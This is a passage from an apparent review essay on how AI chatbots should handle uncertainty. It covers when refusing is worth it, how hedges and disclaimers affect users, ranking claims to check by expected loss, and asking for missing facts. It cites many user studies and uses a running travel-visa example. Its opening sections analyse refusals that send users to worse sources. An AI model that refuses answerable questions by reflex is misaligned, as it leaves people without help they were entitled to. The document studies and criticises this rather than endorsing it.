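The ranking depends on the share of questions that should be refused and on the value of C, both of which a developer might choose differently. Half of the benchmark's questions should be refused, which is probably a far larger share than a travel assistant gets, so the benchmark favours cautious models. The order of the models barely changed for values of C between 0.5 and 4, but it changed substantially from 16 upwards, where the heavy penalty for refusing favours models that attempt more questions.

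The costs of errors are also rough, because they are based on rankings by language models. The models saw four questions at a time and picked those where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. When 25 graduate students did the same for 1,500 questions, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models'. That is decent agreement about which errors are worse, but it doesn't show how much worse they are. Lei and colleagues chose the median cost of 2 themselves, partly because people tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. A company that uses the formula should replace these figures with its own fares, fees and refunds.

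### Where people go after a refusal

The most serious objection to refusing is that it may send people to a worse source. Lei and colleagues assume that users who get no answer may turn to customer support or another system, and they assign the same penalty to every unnecessary refusal. They did not measure where people go, which greatly affects how much harm a refusal does.

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot which documents she needs. A right answer is worth 1 to her, a wrong one is worth −3, and the chatbot is 70% sure. If she acts on its answer, she loses 0.2 on average, so a refusal is better if she then stays at home. But if she acts on a forum post that is right only 60% of the time, she loses 0.6 on average, and the refusal has made things worse. If she reads an official page that is always right, she gains almost 1.

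Across many such travellers, refusing is better than answering if fewer than three quarters of them rely on the forum. If they all do, C is 0.6 and the threshold falls to 60%, so the chatbot should answer whenever it is at least as reliable as the forum. If half use the forum and half use the official page, a refusal is worth 0.2 on average, so C is −0.2 and the threshold rises to 80%. A refusal that links to the official page is likely to do more good than a bare "I can't help with that", and it justifies refusing more often.

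A chatbot can often answer part of a question instead of refusing all of it. Suppose the traveller needs four documents, and the chatbot is 99% sure of three and 75% sure of the fourth. If its mistakes are independent, the full list has only a 73% chance of being right, so a chatbot with a threshold of 90% would decline to give it. The first three have a 97% chance of all being right. The chatbot could name those and decline to give the fourth, so she would have one document to look up instead of four.

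A partial answer is also useful when no better source exists, as when a chatbot tells the woman with the bad knee the results of trials but declines to predict how she will do. Such an answer earns no credit under either accuracy or the simple penalty scheme, because replies are counted only as right, wrong or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these three categories are deliberately simple. To reward partial answers, a developer would have to grade each claim separately and check that the reply points out any important omissions.

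That last check matters because a model can also avoid an error by leaving out a doubtful detail without saying so. The reply can then be entirely true and still leave a traveller stuck at check-in, like the Spanish couple without an ESTA.

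## Hedging in words and what users take from it

A chatbot that is unsure whether the couple need an ESTA can still mention it, either by hedging that one claim ("you probably also need an ESTA") or by giving a number, such as a 70% chance that they need one. The company can also print a disclaimer under every reply that AI makes mistakes. Because the disclaimer is the same under right and wrong answers, it can't help users choose which answers to check.

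Hedges can help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, if wrong answers are hedged more often than right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 visa questions and gets 10% wrong. The table compares a disclaimer, random hedges, and hedges that mark 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| What the chatbot does | Marked answers | Share wrong | Unmarked answers | Share wrong |
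|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer on every answer | 1,000 | 10% | 0 | – |
| Hedges on half the answers at random | 500 | 10% | 500 | 10% |
| Hedges on 70% of wrong and 10% of right answers | 160 | 44% | 840 | 3.6% |

The earlier user, who has $400 to gain and $7,600 to lose, needs an answer to be at least 95% likely to be right before she acts on it unchecked. With only the disclaimer, every answer is 90% likely to be right, so she can't act on any of them without checking. With the well-placed hedges, she can act on the 840 unhedged answers, which gain her $114 each on average, and check or ignore the other 160.

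Her margin for error is small. If the hedges caught only half of the wrong answers, 5.8% of the unhedged ones would be wrong, and she couldn't act on those either. She also has to know how reliable the unhedged answers are, and she can't learn that from the wording. A well-calibrated number would let her apply her own threshold instead of whatever cut-off the developer or the training happened to build into the hedges.

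### What readers take from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can tell how confident a model is in its answer. Participants saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers took each model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. On multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

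Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one version of the test, the long explanations had a median length of 115 words and the short ones 34. A chatbot that adds three paragraphs of background to a doubtful visa answer may therefore make the answer more convincing without helping users judge whether it is right.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models open their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the responses in which the two agreed. For those responses, readers estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no participant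 used a chatbot whose wording consistently followed its confidence.

But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Readers learn from a hedge that an answer may be wrong, but not what a better answer would be, so the hedge's value depends on what they can do next. These participants had to answer from what they knew, while a traveller can check the embassy's page.

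In an earlier experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, a random half of the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Agreement with the engine fell from 80.9% without hedges to 74.8% with them, and the accuracy of people's final answers rose from 63.9% to 72.8%.

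Random hedges probably helped because the engine was so unreliable that any push to look elsewhere did some good. People in that group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Yet they were about equally accurate on both kinds, which suggests that the hedges made them warier of everything the engine told them, much like a disclaimer that people noticed. Participants who had no AI scored 74.2%, so the hedges did little more than undo the harm of using an unreliable engine. If 90% of the answers had been right, people who were just as wary would mostly have checked right answers.

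Wording also matters. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with each of many phrases. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the last two phrases differ by 32 points, which is hard to dismiss, and most writers would treat them as interchangeable.

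### Hedges on right answers

A puzzle experiment from September 2026 shows what a misplaced hedge costs. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded sessions in which a person told an AI model which puzzle piece to place. The participants took that person's role and chose whether to accept each move. All but one group had to decide without seeing the board. (The paper describes the medical experiment as finding no gain in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report a significant one.)

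| Message the participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% |
| With an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |

The original messages gave people no way to tell a right move from a wrong one. An exact description helped even without a hedge, because people could compare it with the instruction.

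For the third row, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to decide where to place the hedges. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right moves fell only slightly. No product could do this, because a developer who knew which answers were wrong would correct them.

A product could use hedges like those in the last row, which appeared whenever the model's stated uncertainty passed a set level. Some fell on right moves, and acceptance of those moves dropped from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%. These figures are rough. Only 13 right moves carried a hedge, Poelitz and colleagues report no significance test for the drop to 49%, and the fall for hedged errors was not statistically significant.

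The model's hedges worked badly because they barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones. Of the moves they marked, 69% were wrong, but about 64% of all the moves in the study were wrong, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. This was partly because the model's uncertainty rose when the instruction was vague but hardly changed when several pieces looked alike. Look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, and the model often chose the wrong one almost as confidently as the right one. Someone asking about one of two similar visa categories might run into the same problem.

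Newer models still have this problem. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, hedging whenever uncertainty was above its median would flag 57% to 68% of wrong moves and 41% to 48% of right ones. If the best rates, 68% and 41%, held for the 1,000 visa answers, 5.7% of the unhedged answers would still be wrong, too many for the user who needs 95% accuracy.

### Whether models' words follow their confidence

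A hedge can also mislead because its wording doesn't match the model's confidence. Researchers call this match faithfulness. They often estimate a model's confidence in a claim by asking the same question many times and counting how often the other answers contradict the claim. Faithfulness differs from calibration, which compares confidence with the truth, so a model that gives the same wrong visa rule every time with complete certainty is still perfectly faithful.

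In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings of hedged sentences to build a program that converts such sentences into confidence scores. Most of the models they tested, including GPT-5, hedged poorly when the prompt contained only the question. Telling the models to hedge when unsure helped. On PopQA's questions about obscure subjects, choosing the more confidently worded of a right and a wrong answer from GPT-5-mini would pick the right one 57% of the time without the instruction and 67% with it. Asking the model for a numerical confidence score raised this to 79%, although on SimpleQA the hedges and the numbers tied at 81%.

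A reader could learn what a model means by "probably" if the model used the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They calculated the average confidence behind each of a model's hedges on one set and used it to predict the model's confidence on other questions. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on questions from a different set. The models ranked their phrases fairly consistently from weak to strong, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the consistency of Qwen3-32B's ranking fell from 0.88 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect. A reader can therefore treat a hedge as a rough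 warning, but can't turn "likely" into a percentage and compare it with an action threshold.

Some models can put a given probability into the right words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities and asked them to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's choices were within about 8 percentage points of experts' usage on average, while seven other models were off by 24 to 41 points.

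All nine models did much worse when they had to say how firm a prediction was. A 70% chance of rain based on a century of records is firmer than a 70% chance based on three days of them, and a person deciding whether to pay for more information needs to know which she has. The models mostly answered "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the data. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 out of 1 on this task, or 0.57 under a different definition of uncertainty.

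Training can bring a model's words closer to its confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, did this with small open models in two stages. In the first, the model writes several answers to a question and attaches a confidence score to each sentence. Training rewards scores that match how consistently the model makes each claim, along with accuracy and a few other qualities. Among answers whose scores match well, it gives extra weight to those where the model also correctly predicted how well they would match. Qwen3-8B's faithfulness averaged 0.83 over ten sets of questions with this "metacognitive" part and 0.51 without it. In the second stage, another model rewrites the answer and turns the scores into hedges.

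| Model | Faithfulness (1 is perfect) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after both stages | 0.82 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, after both stages | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |

The small models ended up more faithful than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the larger models had a special prompt to help them. That doesn't make the small models better advisers, because Gemini was right far more often and its underlying confidence was a better guide to the truth, with a Brier score of 0.15 compared with 0.26 for the trained Llama and 0.19 for the trained Qwen. Faithful wording shows a traveller how confident the model is, but how useful that is to her depends on how often the confident answers turn out right. The same training on a stronger model might give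 her both faithful wording and more reliable confidence, but the study did not test this.

### The same hedge in another language

Even a well-placed hedge can become weaker when translated. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese to answer hard geography questions in both their languages. For each question, participants saw the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on that answer or look it up.

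Japanese speakers often use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", and the models' Japanese answers did too. When GPT-4o had to include some expression of confidence, 59% of its Japanese expressions were weak, compared with about 4% in English. But the same bilingual readers were more likely to rely on an answer in Japanese than in English, whether the expression was weak, moderate or strong. They relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with an average of 66% in English across all the bilingual groups. In French and German, weak and moderate expressions had about the same effect as in English.

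Rathi and colleagues multiply the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share that people relied on. For GPT-4o, the result is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. A developer who only counted hedges would have concluded that the Japanese answers were safer, because they contained more hedges. The two shares come from different sets of questions, so the product is an estimate, not an observed rate of harm. The gap between the languages is still a good reason for a company to test its hedges separately in each language it serves.

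### The decline of medical disclaimers

Standing warnings have been disappearing from medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of chatbots' replies to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain, but the models in between fit the trend. GPT-4 included a disclaimer in 16.5% of replies and Grok Beta in 6%.

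The decline in disclaimers may be a smaller loss than it looks. A disclaimer on every answer doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and one that depends on the topic helps only if some topics produce more errors. Even when disclaimers were more common, they don't seem to have matched the stakes particularly well. GPT-4 added them to 43.7% of its replies about mental health and 24.3% of those about symptoms and treatment, but to only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions, two areas where a wrong answer can do harm within hours.

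Disclaimers can still help. If most readers think a chatbot is 99% accurate when it is 90% accurate, a warning that corrected this would lead them to check more answers, as the random hedges in the medical experiment seem to have done. But counting disclaimers doesn't show whether readers heeded them. A patient asking about a drug interaction would benefit more from a reply that names the two drugs and tells her to ask a pharmacist before taking them together, because she can make that check.

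### Whether high stakes call for more hedging

The visa example gives the best case for more hedging at high stakes. Suppose the developer lowers the bar for hedging, so that the chatbot marks 90% of its wrong answers but also 50% of its right ones. Only 460 of the 1,000 answers then go unhedged, and 2.2% of those are wrong. The user who needs an answer to be at least 95% likely to be right is worse off, because she can now act on only 460 answers instead of 840. But someone who needs 97% couldn't safely act on any answers under the old rule, and now she can act on 460.

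This works only if the hedges distinguish well between right and wrong answers, and the puzzle study suggests that models' own hedges often don't. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are right, people respond to its hedges as they did to those in the study, and rejecting an answer does no harm. Adding the hedges that the researchers placed would then be better than giving an exact description alone once a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good. Adding the model's own hedges would be better only once that ratio reaches about 24. At that ratio the user would do better to ignore the chatbot altogether, so the model's own hedges would never be her best option.

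If a chatbot hedges every answer about medicine or law, readers may also come to treat the hedges as disclaimers and skip them. The Japanese results suggest this, although they reflect the habits of a whole language rather than a few weeks of using one chatbot.

Models don't seem to hedge more at high stakes on their own. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues set their task in six situations, from restaurant tips to cancer and floods, and found that the stakes had no systematic effect on how well the models' phrases matched the numbers. GPT-5.4's performance hardly changed between situations. "Likely" should mean the same thing to a diner as to a patient, so this consistency is desirable.

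The advice that follows the hedge can still depend on the stakes. A chatbot can say "You probably don't need a visa" whether the trip is cheap or expensive, but for an expensive trip it should add a separate sentence that links to the embassy's page and tells the traveller to read it.

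## Pointing to the claim that needs checking

If the traveller asks a chatbot to plan her whole trip, the reply may contain dozens of claims, and she won't check them all. Suppose the chatbot gives a 96% chance that she doesn't need a visa, a 90% chance that a mountain trail will be open, and an 80% chance that the opening hours it lists for a museum are correct. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 69% chance that all three claims are right. A single score of 69% for the itinerary would be accurate but misleading. It is below the 75% action threshold for the trip, so she might stay at home because of doubts about the museum's opening hours.

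Checking a few claims at random doesn't help much with a long answer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many checks a reader would need if an answer is equally likely to be free of errors or to contain two false claims. Even if every claim she checks is right, she has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, to be 80% sure that the whole answer is free of errors, so she needs to know which claims to check first.

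### Ordering checks by expected loss

The best guide to which claim needs checking is the expected loss from each one, which is the chance that the claim is wrong multiplied by what the user would lose by relying on it.

| Claim | Confidence | Amount at risk | Expected loss | Time to check | Expected loss per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visa needed | 96% | $1,200 | $48 | 5 minutes | $9.60 |
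| The trail is open | 90% | $200 | $20 | 10 minutes | $2.00 |
| The museum's hours | 80% | $30 | $6 | 1 minute | $6.00 |

She should check the visa first, even though the chatbot's confidence is highest for that claim. That check removes $48 of her $74 expected loss. If the chatbot listed the most doubtful claim first, she would start with the museum's website, which would remove only $6. Checking the visa first may also spare her the other checks, because she won't need to know about the trail if she can't enter the country.

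The last column matters when her time is short. She would then check the museum before the trail, because looking up its hours takes only a minute. All this assumes that she would act on each claim if she didn't check it, and that the check would settle whether it is true.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a similar rule for choosing which AI answers to review when a company can't review them all. They multiply the chance of error by its severity and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then divide by the cost of the review. They tested the rule on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review only 144. Ranking by the chance of error alone caught about as many wrong answers as the full rule, but reviewers could have corrected only about 43 of them from the evidence at hand, compared with about 102 under the full rule.

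The full rule also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because these were harder to correct. About 67% of the total severity remained, compared with 55% under a rule based only on the chance of error. Park and colleagues planted the errors and set the scores for severity and ease of correction by hand, and no people took part, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but don't show how large it is in practice.

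Ease of correction seems the wrong factor for the traveller's list. If she learns that the visa claim is wrong, she can avoid the loss by not flying, even if she never finds out which visa she needs. The list should reflect how much of the loss a check could prevent.

### What the system has to know

A system needs only good discrimination to rank claims by doubt, but it also needs good calibration to rank them by expected loss. If the chatbot's confidence is three points too high throughout, it reports 99%, 93% and 83% for the three claims. The order of doubt stays the same, but the expected losses become $12, $14 and about $5, and the trail claim moves to the top. Small errors in confidence matter most near 100%, because they are large relative to the chance of being wrong.

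The system also needs the amount the traveller could lose. If her fare and hotel are refundable and a refusal at the border would cost her only $150, the expected loss from the visa claim drops from $48 to $6. A chatbot without this figure could print the amount it assumed next to the claim so that she can correct it.

The list will miss some errors. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring parts of an answer separately, warns that uncertainty scores based on how consistently a model answers are lowest when the model keeps repeating the same false claim. If the model gave the same wrong visa rule every time, that claim would fall to the bottom of the list. One remedy is to replace the model's confidence in the claim with its error rate on past visa questions. If 3% of those answers were wrong, the claim would carry an expected loss of $36 and stay at the top.

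A list of claims can't flag something the answer left out, such as the ESTA that the Spanish couple needed. To catch omissions, the system would have to compare the itinerary with a list of what such a trip requires. It also has to identify claims that share an assumption. If the trail, the museum and a ferry are all open only in summer, the user should check the month once, since that check could prevent the combined loss from all three.

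### A ranked list in use

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing such a list with people. Its 18 participants got long AI-written texts about historical events, scientific topics or individuals' lives, and could make five checks per text before passing it on to a teammate. In one condition, a panel listed the doubtful claims, starting with those most likely to be wrong, with a reason to doubt each claim and a way to check it. In the other, each sentence had a label of low, medium or high support.

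People finished in 22 minutes with the panel and 29 minutes with the labels. With the panel, they also used fewer of their five checks on claims that contained no error, an average of 0.13 compared with 1.75 with the labels. They judged 72.5% of the checked claims correctly with the panel and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant. The panel differed from the labels in several ways, so the ordering may not be why people finished faster.

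Mei and colleagues treat a check that finds no error as a poor use of effort. The traveller's visa check would score badly on that measure because it finds nothing wrong 24 times out of 25, yet it is the best use of her five minutes. A list ordered by expected loss could therefore score worse on the measure and still save people more money. In interviews before the experiment, some people said they already left a doubtful point unchecked if little depended on it.

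Marking some claims can also make people careless about the rest. One participant said of errors in unmarked text that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". *SpanUQ* also warns that readers may reasonably assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text when nobody has. A short list of claims to check therefore needs a plain statement that the system has not verified the others.

### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

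*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, FAccT 2026) tested whether it helps simply to show people where an AI answer is uncertain, with 192 people and eight hard medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web before answering yes or no. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw it as a single bar for the whole answer, as a diagram that scored each reasoning step, or as red shading on individual words.

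| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

No format reliably improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancel in the accuracy figures, but they wouldn't cancel for a patient who loses more from a wrong answer than she gains from a right one.

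The diagram of reasoning steps reduced outside checking without raising agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people studied the diagram instead of looking elsewhere, which would be a mistake whenever a quick lookup could settle the claim. But people with the diagram targeted their searches better. They searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, whereas the group that saw no uncertainty showed no significant difference. The diagram group's accuracy did not suffer noticeably, perhaps because these questions were so hard to check. One participant reported verifying carefully and still got only half of them right.

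The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects. The shading came from the probability the model assigned to each word, while the other two displays used scores the model gave when prompted. A model can assign a word a low probability because several others would fit, so dark shading doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful fact. The displays also looked very different, and the diagram included arguments against the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues reply that each level of detail calls for its own method and display, and that forcing them all into one format would be unrealistic. That is a fair defence of the study as a comparison of three possible products, but a company choosing between them still wouldn't know whether to change the level of detail, the source of the scores or the graphics.

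None of the three displays reflected how harmful a mistake would be. The shading could draw a patient's attention to an unusual adjective and leave the dose beside it unshaded.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

After finding the claim that matters, a user needs something to check it against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations and source links. Its 308 participants saw AI answers to difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and half of the answers were wrong.

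| What came with the answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Sources helped in both cases. Adding an explanation to the sources helped when the AI was right but hurt when it was wrong, so whether to add one depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, sources with an explanation would produce more right answers than sources alone if the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, leaving out the explanation would be better only if the harm from accepting a wrong answer were nearly seven times the benefit of accepting a right one.

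Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source, so most got little from the sources directly. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were real and mostly accurate, which users of a chatbot can't take for granted.

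Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People were right 30% of the time when the wrong explanation was inconsistent and 17% of the time when it was consistent. This is a reason to show the figures behind a conclusion, since a summary without them would have hidden the contradiction.

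A user who is given a link has to find the relevant passage herself, but a system could find it for her. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, and 30% of these were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third an AI-written explanation. A correct judgement took an average of 46 seconds with the article, 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the explanation.

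Overall accuracy differed little, at 86%, 83% and 81%. But judging by the acceptance rates, people given the explanation accepted roughly 59% of the wrong facts, compared with 26% for the article and 19% for the paragraphs. The prompt had asked the AI to justify each fact, so a more neutral explanation might mislead people less. People given the paragraphs rejected more of the right facts, especially in lists and summaries, where three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to judge.

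People's trust doesn't always move this way. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, AMCIS 2026) reports an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. It argues that cues such as "I'm not sure" prompt users to verify what an AI agent tells them, and it found that verifying improved the user's experience. People who verified through the agent's explanations reported lower trust and reliance than people who checked sources, but found the process more seamless. Seeing a source confirm an answer is a good reason to trust it, so the higher trust among people who checked sources may have been justified. These self-reports don't show which group made better decisions.

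Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Also seeing an explanation did not make them more accurate (48.8%), but their confidence rose for the first time, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

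The same paper found the opposite in a study of 80 people answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. With the AI's explanation, people were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% with its answer alone, and they corrected more of its mistakes. This is probably because a logic question contains everything needed to test the argument. The traveller can't check a visa rule this way, however clear the AI's argument, because the rule is on the embassy's page.

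*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) supports the need for outside information. The study measured whether explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, mostly using other language models as the readers. Explanations from more accurate models did not help more. Rewording the explanations or adding well-calibrated hedges did not help, but adding the results of an outside fact check did.

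Explanations can still point people to evidence they already have. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players working with AI teammates. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The AI's stated confidence was much less useful, because when players and the AI disagreed, it was barely better than chance at showing who was right.

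### What a checkable answer contains

For each claim near the top of the list, the chatbot should give the claim, its source and date, the quickest independent check, and the latest point when checking still helps. It could tell the traveller that she doesn't need a visa for a week's stay, quote the sentence from the embassy's page with the date of its last update, and ask her to confirm that the page covers her passport before she pays for the flight. The check has to be independent because asking the same chatbot again may only repeat the mistake.

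The last useful moment for a check depends on what she could still do with the result. Before she pays, checking the visa requirement can save her the whole $1,200. After she has bought non-refundable tickets, it can still save the trip if she has time to get a visa. If a visa takes three weeks, she has to check at least three weeks before she leaves. She can check the museum's hours on the morning of her visit, when the website will also be more current. She therefore doesn't have to do both checks in the same five minutes, and a good list would show each one when it is due.

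| Part of the answer | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| The specific claim | Tested by Mei and colleagues with 18 people, but only together with other features |
| Its source | Tested by Kim and colleagues as links and by Irons and colleagues as passages |
| The date of the source | Reasoned only |
| The quickest independent check | Partly tested: people followed the main suggestion in 43 of 90 checks with Mei and colleagues' panel, but its separate effect is unknown |
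| The last useful moment to check | Reasoned only |
| Order by expected loss | Reasoned, with a simulation of a similar rule by Park and colleagues but no test with people |

A fairly small experiment could test which order works better. Researchers could give people itineraries with planted errors, time for only two checks, and a sum of money that shrinks by a different amount for each error they miss. Half would get a list of claims starting with the most doubtful one, and half would get a list starting with the claim that carries the largest expected loss. The researchers should compare how much money each group has left, because counting the errors found would favour the list ordered by doubt.

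## Asking for missing facts before giving advice

A chatbot with correct entry rules for every country can still give a traveller the wrong answer if she hasn't said which passport she holds. This uncertainty about the user's case differs from uncertainty about the world, such as whether a country has changed its rules. The same problem arises when a patient leaves out a symptom, or when a buyer asks whether she can still cancel a contract but doesn't say when she signed it.

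The rule is on the embassy's page, but only the traveller can clear up the doubt about her passport, and she can do it in seconds.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the chatbot's information about visa rules is fully accurate, and nine in ten people who ask about a certain country hold a passport that needs no visa. If it tells everyone who asks that they have a 90% chance of not needing one, it is perfectly calibrated. But the figure is wrong for every person, because the true chance is 100% for those who hold such a passport and zero for the rest.

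If the chatbot asks about her passport first, the question is as useful as a perfect check of an answer given at 90% confidence. For the $1,200 trip, asking is worth $120 on average and takes her only a few seconds of typing.

A confidence score based on consistency won't reveal the missing fact if the model always assumes the most common passport.

But asking doesn't remove doubt about the rule. If the chatbot is only 95% sure of the rule for her passport, she should still read the embassy's page before she pays.

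### Ask, answer conditionally or state the assumption

A chatbot that lacks a fact can ask for it, answer conditionally ("if you hold passport A, you can go; if you hold passport B, you need to apply for a visa first"), or give one answer and state the assumption behind it. The best choice depends on how many facts are missing, whether the user can tell which case applies to her, and what happens if she misreads the answer or doesn't write back.

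| Response | Traveller asking about a visa | Man who writes only that his head hurts badly |
|---|---|---|
| State the assumption | Enough if nearly all users hold the same passport and the booking is refundable | Unsafe, because he may skim past it |
| Answer conditionally | Good if only the passport matters and there are two groups of countries | Best first step: list the signs that mean he needs emergency help now |
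| Ask | Best if the passport, length of stay, purpose and stopovers all matter | Best second step, once he knows when not to wait |

Conditional answers quickly become unwieldy. One yes-or-no fact needs two branches, but four such facts can need sixteen, and the traveller would have to find the one that applies to her. Asking her four questions first would leave her with less to read.

A man who asks a chatbot about his headache shouldn't have to answer four questions before he learns that a sudden, severe headache is an emergency. He may put the phone down after the first reply, so that reply has to be safe on its own. The chatbot can then ask about his other symptoms.

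### What people leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), reports the largest experiment described here on how ordinary people use chatbots for medical advice. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very bad headache. Participants had to choose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance and name the conditions that had led them to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

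The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website.

Models given the full scenarios named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

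The transcripts show where the models' advantage disappeared.

| A relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model saw the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| During the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

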